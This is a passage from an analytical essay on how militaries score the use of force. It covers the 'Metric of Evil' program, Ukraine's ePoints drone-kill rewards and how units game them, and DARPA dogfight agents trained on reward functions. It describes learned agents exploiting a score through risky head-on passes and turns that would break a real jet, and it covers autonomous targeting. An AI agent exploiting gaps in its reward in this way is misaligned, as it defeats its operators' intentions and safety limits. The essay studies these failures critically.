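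CNA also suggests introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water. That is sensible, but it makes the comparison harder. The weapons would have a low error rate partly because they had the easiest missions, so a fair comparison would be with people doing the same job. Because a weapon that never fires makes no inadvertent attacks, the comparison would also have to include how well the weapons did that job.

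CNA's case against a human at the trigger is also less clear than its examples suggest. In April 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Iraq misclassified a Navy jet as an incoming ballistic missile. The operator switched the system to its firing mode without examining the track, and the Patriot automatically shot the jet down, killing the pilot. CNA uses the case to illustrate human error, but the Patriot's misclassification came first, and an operator who checked it could have prevented the death.

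### A "metric of evil"

The US Army funded the Metric of Evil, a program that researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville built to help commanders compare two courses of action. It tried to express how morally bad an operation would be as a single number. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* (Reed and Jones, 2013) describes how the program worked and where it fell short. Gregory Reed, who had helped to develop it, and Nicholaos Jones saw it as a necessary step towards machines that could make ethical judgements, although it was not meant to control robots.

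The researchers listed 27 kinds of harm, such as civilians killed, people left homeless, cultural buildings destroyed and treaties broken. A user entered high and low estimates for each, with a level of confidence, and stated whether the harm would be intended or merely foreseen. In simplified form, the program then calculated

*E* = Σ *wᵢ* × *kᵢ* × *nᵢ*ᴰ,

where *nᵢ* is the amount of harm of kind *i*, *wᵢ* is its weight and *kᵢ* depends on intention. The exponent *D* determines how much additional harm of the same kind adds to the score.

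To set the weights, the researchers asked 35 people to judge episodes from four historical cases. Twenty were Army officers, sergeants or civilian employees, and the others were clergy or academics. They judged, for instance, whether American actions in Afghanistan had been more or less evil than the Taliban's. The researchers then adjusted the weights step by step so that the program agreed with the experts as often as possible about which side was worse.

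| | Every harm keeps some weight | Weights may fall to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 30% | 90% |
| Civilians captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Enemy captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| The other 24 harms together | 67% | 0% |
| Exponent *D* | 0.85 | 0.5 |

The second version agreed better with the experts, and Reed and Jones take this as a sign that some of the harms on the list distort the judgement. But a program that can set weights to zero has more freedom to fit the same answers, so its better fit is unsurprising. Reed and Jones accept that four cases and 35 experts are too few for general conclusions. Civilian deaths may have decided those four comparisons even if they are not nine-tenths of what matters in war.

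Taken literally, the better-fitting version would lead to some terrible decisions. A plan that wounded a thousand civilians and made ten thousand homeless would score zero if nobody died, went missing or was captured. The exponent of 0.5 means that the score rises with the square root of the number killed. Without the weight and the factor for intention, one death scores 1 and a hundred score 10, so the hundred-and-first adds only 0.05, a twentieth of what the first did. One strike that kills 100 civilians therefore scores 10, while two strikes that kill 50 each score about 14.1 in total, so software that minimised this score would favour killing the same number of civilians in fewer strikes.

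Reed and Jones identify deeper limitations. The program ranks two actions without determining whether either is permissible, so the "lesser evil" may still be a crime. Some experts found the definition of evil hard to work with and substituted their own, which makes it unclear what the fitted numbers measure. The weights also depend on who the experts are. In a 2006 Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, so a program fitted to their answers might have had quite different weights. The program's results also come without an explanation, because its equations do not represent the experts' reasons. Reed and Jones worry that some commanders would ignore it for that reason and that others would trust it uncritically.

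The Metric of Evil scores only harm, and for a robot its most serious omission is military advantage. This may be acceptable for a commander who has already decided to act and uses the score as one consideration among several, but a machine that only minimised the score would never fire. To make it fight, its designers would have to let military gains offset civilian deaths at some rate, and neither the law nor the 35 experts had supplied one.

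## Ukraine's points for verified drone strikes

Ukraine's government sets its own weights for a war still in progress, whereas the Metric of Evil took its weights from 35 people's judgements of past wars. Since August 2024, Ukrainian drone units have earned points for killing Russian soldiers and destroying their equipment, and have exchanged the points for more drones. In the autumn of 2025, killing an infantryman earned 12 points, enough for nine basic attack drones at that summer's prices.

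The scheme's official name is Army of Drones Bonus, but most people call it ePoints. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation and now defence minister, proposed it in the summer of 2023. He says in Shuster (2025), *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*, that senior officers thought the idea was insane. Nearly a year later he presented it to President Volodymyr Zelensky, who ordered the generals to carry it out.

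### From strike to purchase

A claim usually needs video from two drones. A small attack drone films its approach until it explodes, and a surveillance drone films the result from above. A pilot quoted in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) said his crew often lacked one of the two videos, for instance because the surveillance drone had been busy directing artillery. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* also reports a minimum of two videos.

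The unit uploads its videos to DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops in one shared picture of the front. Reviewers in Kyiv check each claim and decide whether the drone hit its target or destroyed it. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one reviewer said his team went through thousands of hits a day. At the end of the month, a board of officers and experts confirms the strikes, adds up the points and ranks the units.

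The ranking used to leak to the press, and the government later began publishing it. Pavlo Yelizarov, whose unit at first refused to join the scheme, told Shuster that the list helps the Russians decide which Ukrainian units to attack. But most commanders welcomed the publicity, because their units depend partly on private donations.

Units spend their points on Brave1 Market, a government website where they order directly from manufacturers and the state pays. In June 2025, a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, one with a thermal camera 4.5, and a Vampire, a heavy six-rotor bomber, 43, according to DT Next's *Gamifying the war*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Delivery takes about ten days on average by official figures, though one captain complained to Shevko that her company had been waiting almost six months. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet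 drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that units ordered $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year. These orders supplement what the army issues centrally.

Colombian soldiers earned leave and promotions for themselves. A Ukrainian pilot's points go to the unit, but the incentive is still strong. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot, called the points "a lifeline" in Business Insider's *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), because his regiment can use them to buy the drones its crews know how to fly.

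A unit can replace the drones it uses up from its own results if

*p* × *v* ≥ *c*,

where *p* is the chance that one drone makes a verified kill, *v* is the points for the kill and *c* is the price of the drone. With *c* = 1.3 and *v* = 12, the unit needs a kill from about 11 per cent of its drones. When an infantryman was worth 6 points, it needed 22 per cent. A unit above the line ends the month with more drones than it started with, and one below the line has to rely on central supply or donations. Fedorov described the process approvingly to The Guardian, in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025), as "a self-reinforcing cycle". The pilot who spoke to Shevko compared it to football's Premier League, in which a club without money can never catch up.

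### What each target is worth

The government has changed the values many times, and published accounts do not always agree on what they were.

| Date | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At or soon after the launch | infantryman killed: 2, 3 or 4 | BBC, Shevko and Shuster respectively |
| Spring 2025 | infantryman 6; tank 40; rocket launcher up to 50 | Shuster |
| June 2025 | infantryman "up to 12"; drone operator 3.2 | Shevko |
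| July 2025 | infantryman 6; tank destroyed 40, damaged 20; capture worth ten kills | BBC |
| October 2025 | infantryman killed 12, wounded 8; drone operator killed 25, wounded 15; capture 120; tank destroyed 40, damaged 20; rocket launcher up to 70 | DT Next |
| April 2026 | drone operator worth two infantrymen | Laichter |
| December 2026 | jet-powered attack drone worth five ordinary Shahed-type drones | Laichter |

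The tank's value stayed at 40 points in all these accounts, while the infantryman's rose from 2 to 12. A crew that once had to kill 20 soldiers to earn as much as it did for one tank now had to kill only four. The infantryman's value rose because Russia had pulled its armour back from the front and was sending men forward one to three at a time, on foot or on motorcycles. A pilot quoted by DT Next said that whenever a vehicle did appear, a line of drones was waiting to strike it.

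It is unclear when the reward for killing a soldier rose from 6 points to 12. Shevko reported the rise in June 2025, the BBC still gave 6 in July, and Laichter dates the doubling to September. Figures from Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, suggest a later date. He said that in May 2025 his former brigade hit about 6,500 targets, including 2,221 soldiers, and earned a little over 25,000 points. At 12 points each, killing 2,221 soldiers would have earned 26,652 points, more than the brigade's total, so the higher value was not yet in force unless many of the soldiers were only wounded.

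The April 2026 announcement may have changed less than it seemed to. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports a doubling, but the rule it describes awards twice as many points for an operator as for an infantryman. The ratio was already 25 to 12 in October 2025. The government now classifies the point values, so outsiders cannot tell whether the value for an operator had fallen between October and the announcement.

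Captures earn far more than kills because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own captured soldiers. The scheme has also grown well beyond strikes, and crews now earn points for finding targets that other units then hit and for delivering supplies with ground robots. Evacuating a wounded comrade by robot earns more than hitting an infantry position (Al-Majdalani, 2026, *Gamified War in Ukraine*). In March 2026 the defence ministry added snipers, army helicopters and the mobile teams that shoot down Shahed drones, as well as a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Updated e-Points system*).

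### Hits, casualties and territory

Ukraine counted 819,737 verified drone hits in 2025. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone Army Hit 820,000 Russian Targets in 2025* gives a partial breakdown of 240,000 hits on soldiers, 62,000 on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy equipment. Averre's (2026) *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* reports that the 2026 count had passed 2 million by 19 November, and that monthly hits had risen from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. A hit means that the drone struck its target, which may have survived.

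Casualties did not rise with the hits. Averre gives more than 320,000 Russians killed or seriously wounded in the same period, or roughly 30,000 a month, compared with the 35,000 Zelensky had announced for December 2025. *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives totals that can be used to separate the first million hits of 2026 from the second.

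| Verified hits in 2026 | Killed or seriously wounded | Per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| First million, to about July | 193,500 | 19 |
| Second million, to 19 November | about 126,500 | 13 |

Much of the growth may have come from shooting down drones. The 2025 breakdown includes 32,000 hits on Russian drones, while UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026) reports that DELTA had verified more than 260,000 by August 2026, though the categories may not match exactly. The number of casualties has stayed about level since January, but a reader who saw only the total number of hits could easily think that Ukraine had more than doubled the damage to Russia's army in that time.

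Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that the casualty figures do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to the front. He still thought the trend was moving in Ukraine's favour.

Ukraine's leaders also have a target for Russian casualties. In January 2026 Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia could not replace so many. This is the crossover point that the Americans looked for in Vietnam, though Ukraine has far better evidence for its count of losses than MACV had. In May, Fedorov said that for five months running Russia had lost more men than it could mobilise. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thought it reasonable to assume that losses exceeded recruitment, but said that Russia would not run out of men and that its forces were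 not shrinking significantly.

Results at the front have been mixed. Russian forces took 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). By spring 2026, the Black Bird Group judged that the Russian offensive had clearly lost momentum. Michael Kofman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought Russia's losses were preventing it from building up reserves, but said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. He thought Ukraine also had to regain its advantage in drones, coordinate its drone brigades better with the army corps and, above all, strike further behind the front.

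### Did higher points raise casualties?

Officials have repeatedly attributed the rise in Russian losses to increases in the points awarded for an infantryman. Fedorov told Shuster that "the kill count doubled in a month" after the value rose from 4 to 6 points. The Guardian partly attributed the casualties of September 2025, which were twice those of October 2024, to the second increase, from 6 to 12. Fedorov said in April 2026 that the second increase "paid off".

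The comparison with the previous October is weak. If Laichter is right that the points doubled in September, the new value had little time to affect that month's total. The scheme had also grown to 400 units, according to the Guardian, up from 95 "in August". Shevko had counted over 420 by June 2025, so the 95 probably refers to August 2024, when the scheme began. Quadrupling the number of units that report their kills could double the total even if no crew changed its targets.

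Officials have better evidence in what happened next. Drone teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, and Ukraine reported 35,000 for December, a rise of 94 per cent in three months. To see what the points might have contributed, it helps to split the total into three factors:

casualties = drones flown × share sent against soldiers × share of those that kill or seriously wound one.

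Awarding more points for infantry should mainly raise the second factor. By Brovdi's figures, soldiers made up 34 per cent of his old brigade's hits in May 2025. Early in 2026 they made up 39 per cent of the hits by all the units he commanded, as Gusiev reports in *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering*. If nothing else had changed, this rise would have increased casualties by about 15 per cent. The estimate is rough, because the two figures cover different units and count hits rather than flights, but it leaves most of the increase in casualties unexplained.

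The other two factors were rising too. Ukraine was flying many more drones. By October 2025 units had ordered a little over 80,000 drones and electronic warfare systems with their points, and in the first four months of 2026 they received more than 181,000 items. Russia was exposing more infantry, which made soldiers easier to find and hit. Russian losses also usually climb in autumn and winter, when there are fewer leaves to hide under, according to The Washington Post. The season probably lowered losses in summer as well. Between the ministry's announcements of 800,000 and 1 million hits in the summer of 2026, about a month's worth of strikes, it counted another 26,500 casualties, a quarter fewer than in March.

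Crews may also have become more careful to record kills once each was worth 12 points, which would raise the verified count even if no more Russians died.

The points had one indirect effect on casualties, because a unit that earned twice as much for each kill could buy twice as many drones. But the ministry could have achieved that by giving the units more drones. The official claim depends on crews choosing different targets, and there is good testimony that they did. Zhluktenko said that the points were "absolutely" changing what soldiers went after. Kateryna Stepanenko, of the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, told Business Insider that newer point values had encouraged units to attack barracks and lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front. It seems safe to conclude that the points change which targets crews attack, but not that they doubled Russian losses. The ministry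 holds a dated video of every verified strike, so it could test this by comparing the targets that the same crews hit in the weeks just before and after each change in point values.

### Disputed credit and disabled vehicles

The BBC asked more than a dozen units about the points system in 2025 and got mixed answers. A soldier of the 22nd Mechanised Brigade said that little else motivated his exhausted comrades. Another soldier, who gave his name as Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim one another's hits, and that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled.

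The rules give units a reason to compete for credit and to strike vehicles that are already disabled. Artillery, mortars and several drones may all fire at one target, but only one unit can receive the points. For tanks, the list gave 20 points for damage and 40 for destruction, so a crew could still earn points by destroying a tank that could no longer move or shoot. This can be useful, since the Russians might otherwise tow the tank away and repair it, but a crew that does it for the points may be ignoring a more dangerous target nearby.

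Video verification does little to prevent this kind of gaming, because the strikes in the videos are real. It was meant to stop false reporting, and it appears to do that. The founder of one drone unit told Shuster that it prevented units from inflating their reports to the high command. A unit in Vietnam could invent 250 bodies over the radio, but that would be very hard if each one required two videos.

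The video requirement also discourages useful missions that crews cannot film. A soldier in a drone regiment told Shevko that his crews flew 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines, but that these flights "don't count" because nobody could confirm the results.

According to Shevko, some units kept intelligence from their neighbours, or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones and left their own positions vulnerable. In online comments collected in dev.ua's *It reminds me of football in the yard*, a self-described soldier wrote that so many drones rushed at each new target that some collided and exploded. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but these fit the other accounts. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone unit, blames what he considers a minority of selfish commanders rather than the points. He said two units that had hit the same vehicle each insisted that the other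 take the credit. He also told The Guardian that his crews sometimes had orders to attack targets worth few points, and that orders came first.

A more serious complaint is that the points favoured the wrong targets. Early in 2026 Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's 59th Brigade, wrote that ePoints had led crews to focus on infantry at the front line, while Russian drones were targeting Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone crews well behind it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) gives his view some support, since it attributes Russia's gains around Pokrovsk to months of attacks on Ukrainian supply routes.

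Brovdi's figures partly support O'Leary's view. His units struck at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres, and infantry made up 39 per cent of their hits, compared with a planned 30 per cent. But Brovdi blamed the corps commanders, who all asked him to strike infantry, and a shortage of crews, who covered less than a third of the front. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a reconnaissance officer in O'Leary's former brigade, thought O'Leary was essentially right but had left out Russian jamming. Most Ukrainian attack drones sent their video on two common frequencies, which the Russians now jammed behind their own lines. If Brovdi and Karpiuk are right, many crews would have stayed near the front however points were awarded.

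### Lawyers, reformers and critics

Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme aids lawful conduct, because units that must film their attacks to earn better weapons leave a record that investigators can examine later. The record may deter war crimes. It can also protect soldiers against false accusations by showing reviewers what the soldiers could see when they decided to strike. Most of the air strikes in the previous section left outsiders with much less evidence.

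Bird and Lukomski concede that a unit may be free to withhold footage of questionable attacks, and that the points could encourage crews to strike on incomplete intelligence. They expect the shortage of munitions to restrain hasty strikes, but the exchange rate makes this doubtful. A crew can get a drone for 1.3 points and earn 12 for a kill, so a strike with one chance in nine of success earns back the drone's points on average. A crew short of drones therefore has a reason to gamble.

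Reviewers may also find it hard to tell from a video who was killed. In a thermal night-time clip that Fedorov showed Shuster, the soldier looked more like a white blob than a human being. Close to the front, almost anyone on foot may well be a soldier. But the scheme now encourages attacks on lorries 100 kilometres away, where a mistake about who is driving seems more likely.

Joe Murphy, who studies international politics at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the scheme is a reform of procurement and logistics, prompted by a long war of attrition and an urgent need for equipment. He says that comparisons to a video game miss this, and that critics have misread the scheme by applying ideas from earlier American drone campaigns. He accepts that it raises moral, psychological and legal questions. The soldiers' testimony supports his main point, since they talk far more about getting drones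 than about playing.

The points system, though, allocates equipment according to what a unit destroyed last month, while a supply officer needs to know what the unit will face next month. A developer quoted by Shevko asked what would happen if quiet sectors suddenly became active. Central supply can cover the shortfall, but only if someone sends extra drones to the units with low scores.

Other critics worry about the points' effect on people. Gyunduz Mamedov, a former Ukrainian prosecutor who advises the armed forces on the ethics of drone warfare, told Shuster that he wanted soldiers to come home "as human beings, not as killing machines", and that some new systems made this harder. Dymytro called the scheme the product of a "twisted mental habit" of turning everything into profit. Al-Majdalani argues, more practically, that units may organise themselves around whatever earns points, waste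 munitions on targets that other teams are already attacking, and neglect slow work such as repair. He wants commanders to debate every change in the points as a strategic decision.

Murphy and these critics disagree less than they seem to, because a reform can get drones to the front in ten days and still harm the people who use it. No one knows whether the points scheme harms them more than ordinary drone warfare does. Pilots killed at a distance before the scheme existed, so a study would have to compare similar crews with and without points. That would be difficult because 95 per cent of drone units are already enrolled.

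### Changing the prices

The point values changed in response to complaints more often than any of the earlier measures of success. At first, when infantrymen were worth few points, some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. The value of an infantryman rose to 6 points after heated meetings between drone commanders and General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief. Karpiuk then objected that awarding 12 points for an infantryman and 3.2 for a drone operator rewarded killing "cannon fodder" rather than Russia's most dangerous soldiers. By October, a drone operator was worth 25 points.

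A crew that cares only about points will compare *p* × *v* for each target, with *p* now meaning the chance of a verified kill with one drone. An operator worth two infantrymen is the better choice only if the crew's chance of killing him is more than half its chance of killing an infantryman. Operators hide well behind the front, so many crews' chance will be lower than that. Raising the points for one target lowers the relative value of all the others. When infantry went from 6 points to 12, a tank's value fell from nearly seven infantrymen to just over three, although it still earned 40 points.

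The number of points offered also has no effect if *p* is zero. A crew whose video signal cannot get through the jamming will not reach a target 20 kilometres away, and a crew that reaches it without a second camera earns nothing. The ministry can sometimes fix this by supplying better equipment or changing the rule. In April 2026, for example, it removed the limit on how far from the front a unit could earn points for locating drone crews.

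The latest change shows how long a correction can take. On 29 September, Altman (2026) reported in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that Russia's new jet-powered attack drones fly too fast and too high for many of the cheap interceptors that Ukraine relies on. The ministry announced the fivefold reward more than nine weeks later, on 4 December. РБК-Україна's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"* says the ministry wants to encourage units to use fast interceptors and automatic gun turrets. At five times the points, a unit earns more on average by chasing a jet drone than an ordinary Shahed if its chance of success is more than a fifth as high. But a unit that spends its time on jet drones lets some ordinary ones through, and five of those may do more damage than one jet drone.

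Such a mistake would be easy to correct, because the ministry can see in DELTA what units shoot down and change the points again. DELTA does not record other distortions, such as a unit withholding intelligence from a neighbouring brigade. The points for finding targets encourage units to share intelligence, but only where the rules recognise the contribution. An infantryman is also worth the same number of points whether he is about to overrun a trench or is sitting in a wood where he threatens nobody, so a commander has to set the priority by order, as Fedorenko does.

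American officials in Vietnam hid the formula for hamlet grades from the advisers who filled in the forms. Ukraine cannot protect its scores by keeping the point values secret, because the points change crews' behaviour only if crews know the values.

### Strike footage as training data

The videos that earn points also help to train software to recognise targets. The team behind DELTA runs a platform for this training called Avengers Labs. According to Averre, it holds about 5 million annotated battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and drones, most of which came from DELTA. An existing detection system, also called Avengers, analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. In October 2025 the AI built into DELTA took an average of 2.2 seconds to detect equipment and was 70 per cent accurate, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare*.

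Ukraine has begun to share the platform with its allies. In August 2026 it reached an agreement with Britain, where 92 defence companies applied for access and 12 received it. Denmark's military signed a similar agreement in November.

Some Ukrainian units are experimenting with software that can decide when to fire, and strikes made with it earn the same points as any others. "A kill is a kill," Fedorov told Shuster. The developer of the Vampire drone said his company had the technology for fully autonomous targeting but would not offer it to units without a solid way to prevent errors.

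The points may have affected what this software learns. This is an inference from how the scheme works, since no account of Avengers Labs gives the number of images of each kind in its archive. Crews film more of what earns points, and reviewers accept only strikes that are clear on video. An archive built largely from those recordings would contain many infantrymen near the front, fewer targets deep in the rear, and even fewer people or objects that crews saw and rightly did not attack, such as civilians. DELTA also collects ordinary surveillance video, which may fill some of these gaps.

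Having many pictures of common targets is useful, but software can also learn how common something was in the archive and apply that frequency everywhere. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the people on foot in the training images are soldiers. The software detects a person carrying something long, which is three times as likely for a soldier as for a civilian. By Bayes's rule, the odds that this person is a soldier are 9 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. In a village where only one person in ten is a soldier, the odds are (1/9) × 3 = 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. Software that still used the archive's proportion would calculate 96 per cent in the village too.

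Developers can correct for this by giving rare cases more weight in training or by adding footage of civilians, provided they know how the archive differs from the place where the weapon will operate. Knowing how the point values have changed would help British and Danish developers work out which targets crews had reason to film and when, but the current values are classified.

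## Reward functions in simulated combat and what agents learned from them

Target-recognition software can learn from labelled pictures such as Ukraine's strike videos, while software that manoeuvres an aircraft can learn from a score. In August 2020 a program trained on a score by Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It had reached the final by flying straight at its opponents, firing its gun and turning away at the last moment, a tactic that American training rules forbid human pilots to use.

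### The contest and its score

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University organised the contest, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Eight teams trained agents, programs that choose actions, in a simulator that set one F-16 against another. The laboratory supplied practice opponents, ranging from the simplest, "Zombie", which flew straight and level, to the best, which had learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. In the three-day final, the four leading teams played a knockout round, and the winning agent then fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

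Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, set out the scoring in their account of Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. Each aircraft started with a stock of health. It lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, two degrees wide and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet,

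damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

The damage rate was 1 when the aircraft were 500 feet apart, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. There was no damage inside 500 feet. An aircraft also lost if it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. The simulator did not model bullets, so pointing the nose accurately at the opponent from the right distance counted as shooting. It also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, without the errors of a real sensor.

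The contest used this score for evaluation. Each team could write its own reward function for training, and most of the interesting choices were in those functions.

### What Lockheed rewarded

An agent that starts by moving the controls at random will rarely point within a degree of an enemy fighter, so it may never score or learn. Lockheed's team therefore used reward shaping, which gives extra points for steps that should lead to success. They trained three policies, or learned rules for choosing actions, each with a different reward. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among them ten times a second.

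The "control zone" policy learned to fight as pilots are taught to, by getting behind the opponent and staying there. The two "shooter" policies learned mainly to point the aircraft's nose at the opponent from any direction. The difference appears in the position-dependent part of the reward. These values come from putting three simple positions into the published formulas.

| Position | Control zone | Shooters |
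|---|---|---|
| Agent directly behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| The two aircraft head-on | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent directly behind the agent and pointing at it | −1 | −1 |

The shooters could get at most zero from this term. Meeting an enemy head-on was as bad for the control zone policy as having one on its tail, but for the shooters it was as good as being on the enemy's tail. Pope and colleagues point out that the shooters accordingly learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

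Other terms rewarded an agent for having the opponent in its sights and penalised it for being in the opponent's. A penalty for flying low took effect at around 1,300 feet, leaving a margin above the contest's minimum altitude. The shooters' reward did not discourage near-collisions. Only the control zone policy had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only when the agent was chasing from behind and risked overshooting.

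A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the policies, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. This was a human check on the reward, but it covered only simulated fights.

The organisers, DeMay and colleagues, warn that reward shaping is prone to encouraging behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game", and that it can keep an agent from finding the best strategy because the developer has already specified part of the solution. For their own agents, they preferred to start with easy tasks and gradually make them harder.

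Lockheed's agent won more simulated fights when its reward included shaping terms. The team tested 13 versions of the complete agent in 300 fights each. In one version, the selector's reward consisted only of the two gun terms, which made it the closest match to the contest's score. That version won 150 fights and lost 59. Two later versions used the same three policies but added small penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying low. One won 179 fights and lost 60, and the other won 184 and lost 58. The reward closest to the contest's score therefore produced worse results by that score, although the later versions also trained from a different mix of starting positions, which may explain part of the difference.

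### Was the head-on attack gaming?

Heron's agent attacked head-on more consistently than Lockheed's. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, the agent turned towards its enemy at the start of each fight and sometimes passed within 100 feet of it. It scored 213 kills against the other programs and was destroyed 16 times. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the losing agents, said the face-on shot was difficult and that fighter pilots don't typically use it.

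In training, American pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The rule prevents accidents, but it also reflects a danger in war, where a pilot who blows up an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine.

The contest's score pushed agents the other way. Suppose that an agent keeps its aim throughout a head-on pass at constant closing speed and breaks off at a distance of *b* feet. Adding up the damage along the way shows that it inflicts

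((3,000 − *b*) / 2,500)²

of the damage available in the pass, for any *b* from 500 to 3,000. Breaking off at 1,500 feet yields 36 per cent and at 1,000 feet 64 per cent. The last 500 feet of the firing zone are therefore worth more than a third of the total. If the aircraft are closing at 1,200 miles an hour, an agent that waits for all of it has about 0.28 seconds left to avoid a collision. Passing within 100 feet earned nothing in itself, since damage stopped at 500 feet, but it is what one would expect from an agent that held its aim for as long as it paid to.

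This was correct play under the rules, because the agent had to reduce its opponent's health to zero and did so. The rules that Pope and colleagues describe list only gun damage and low flying as ways to lose, and contain no penalty for a close pass. Lockheed's team knew that their own shooters would attack head-on, so the behaviour did not surprise them.

In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the contest's goal was to earn pilots' respect by showing that an agent could quickly learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated dogfight. He accurately described the agent as beating a human pilot "in this limited environment".

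The 5–0 score is the wrong measure of how the agent would do in a real F-16, because it left out wreckage, collisions and the value of getting the aircraft back. How much these omissions matter depends on the aircraft. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could serve as sacrificial escorts for human ones. A commander might gladly lose a cheap drone to destroy an enemy fighter, so a head-on attack that ends in a collision could be a good tactic. With a pilot aboard, the same attack would be reckless. The score could not distinguish the two cases, though it did not need to for the purposes of the contest.

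The result against Banger is also weaker evidence than it appears from the score. He had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks, which lengthened the fights, but he never fired a shot. He was using an unfamiliar headset against an opponent with perfect information, and GTRI thought the outcome might have been different in a real aircraft. Still, Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one company's program.

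### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put learned agents into the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified to be flown by experimental software. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first real dogfights, in September 2023, between an AI-flown F-16 and one with a human pilot.

The agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme, told reporters that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Some of the simulated wins may therefore have relied on turns that would have damaged a real jet. The team added rules to prevent this before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

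According to Breaking Defense, the team also wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes revised the flight software within a day. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. Under the AlphaDogfight scoring, an agent that broke off a head-on pass at that distance would have scored 16 per cent of the available damage.

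Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the earlier test flights and never had to take control from the software. DARPA also reported that the AI broke none of the training rules that set safety and ethical norms for airmen, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

In 2020 the agents were judged by who won, but Hefron told Defense One (2024) that this question did not capture what the later flights had tested. The flights were meant to show that a team could test such agents safely. The dogfight results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many fights the agents won once they had to respect the aircraft's limits and the training rules. That number would be the most useful measure of how much the safety rules reduced the agents' performance.

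Later work enforced the limits outside the agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a program that sits between whoever is flying and the aircraft's controls. As the aircraft nears a limit, the program blends in commands from a backup controller that keeps it safe. The program passed all 14 test points flown on the X-62A in September 2024, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. That is a small number of tests, and the pilots could not search for gaps through millions of simulated flights as a learning agent can. But the program can enforce its limits whatever reward the agent was trained on. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) makes a similar case for hypersonic aircraft, arguing that reward functions alone often fail to prevent unsafe behaviour during learning.

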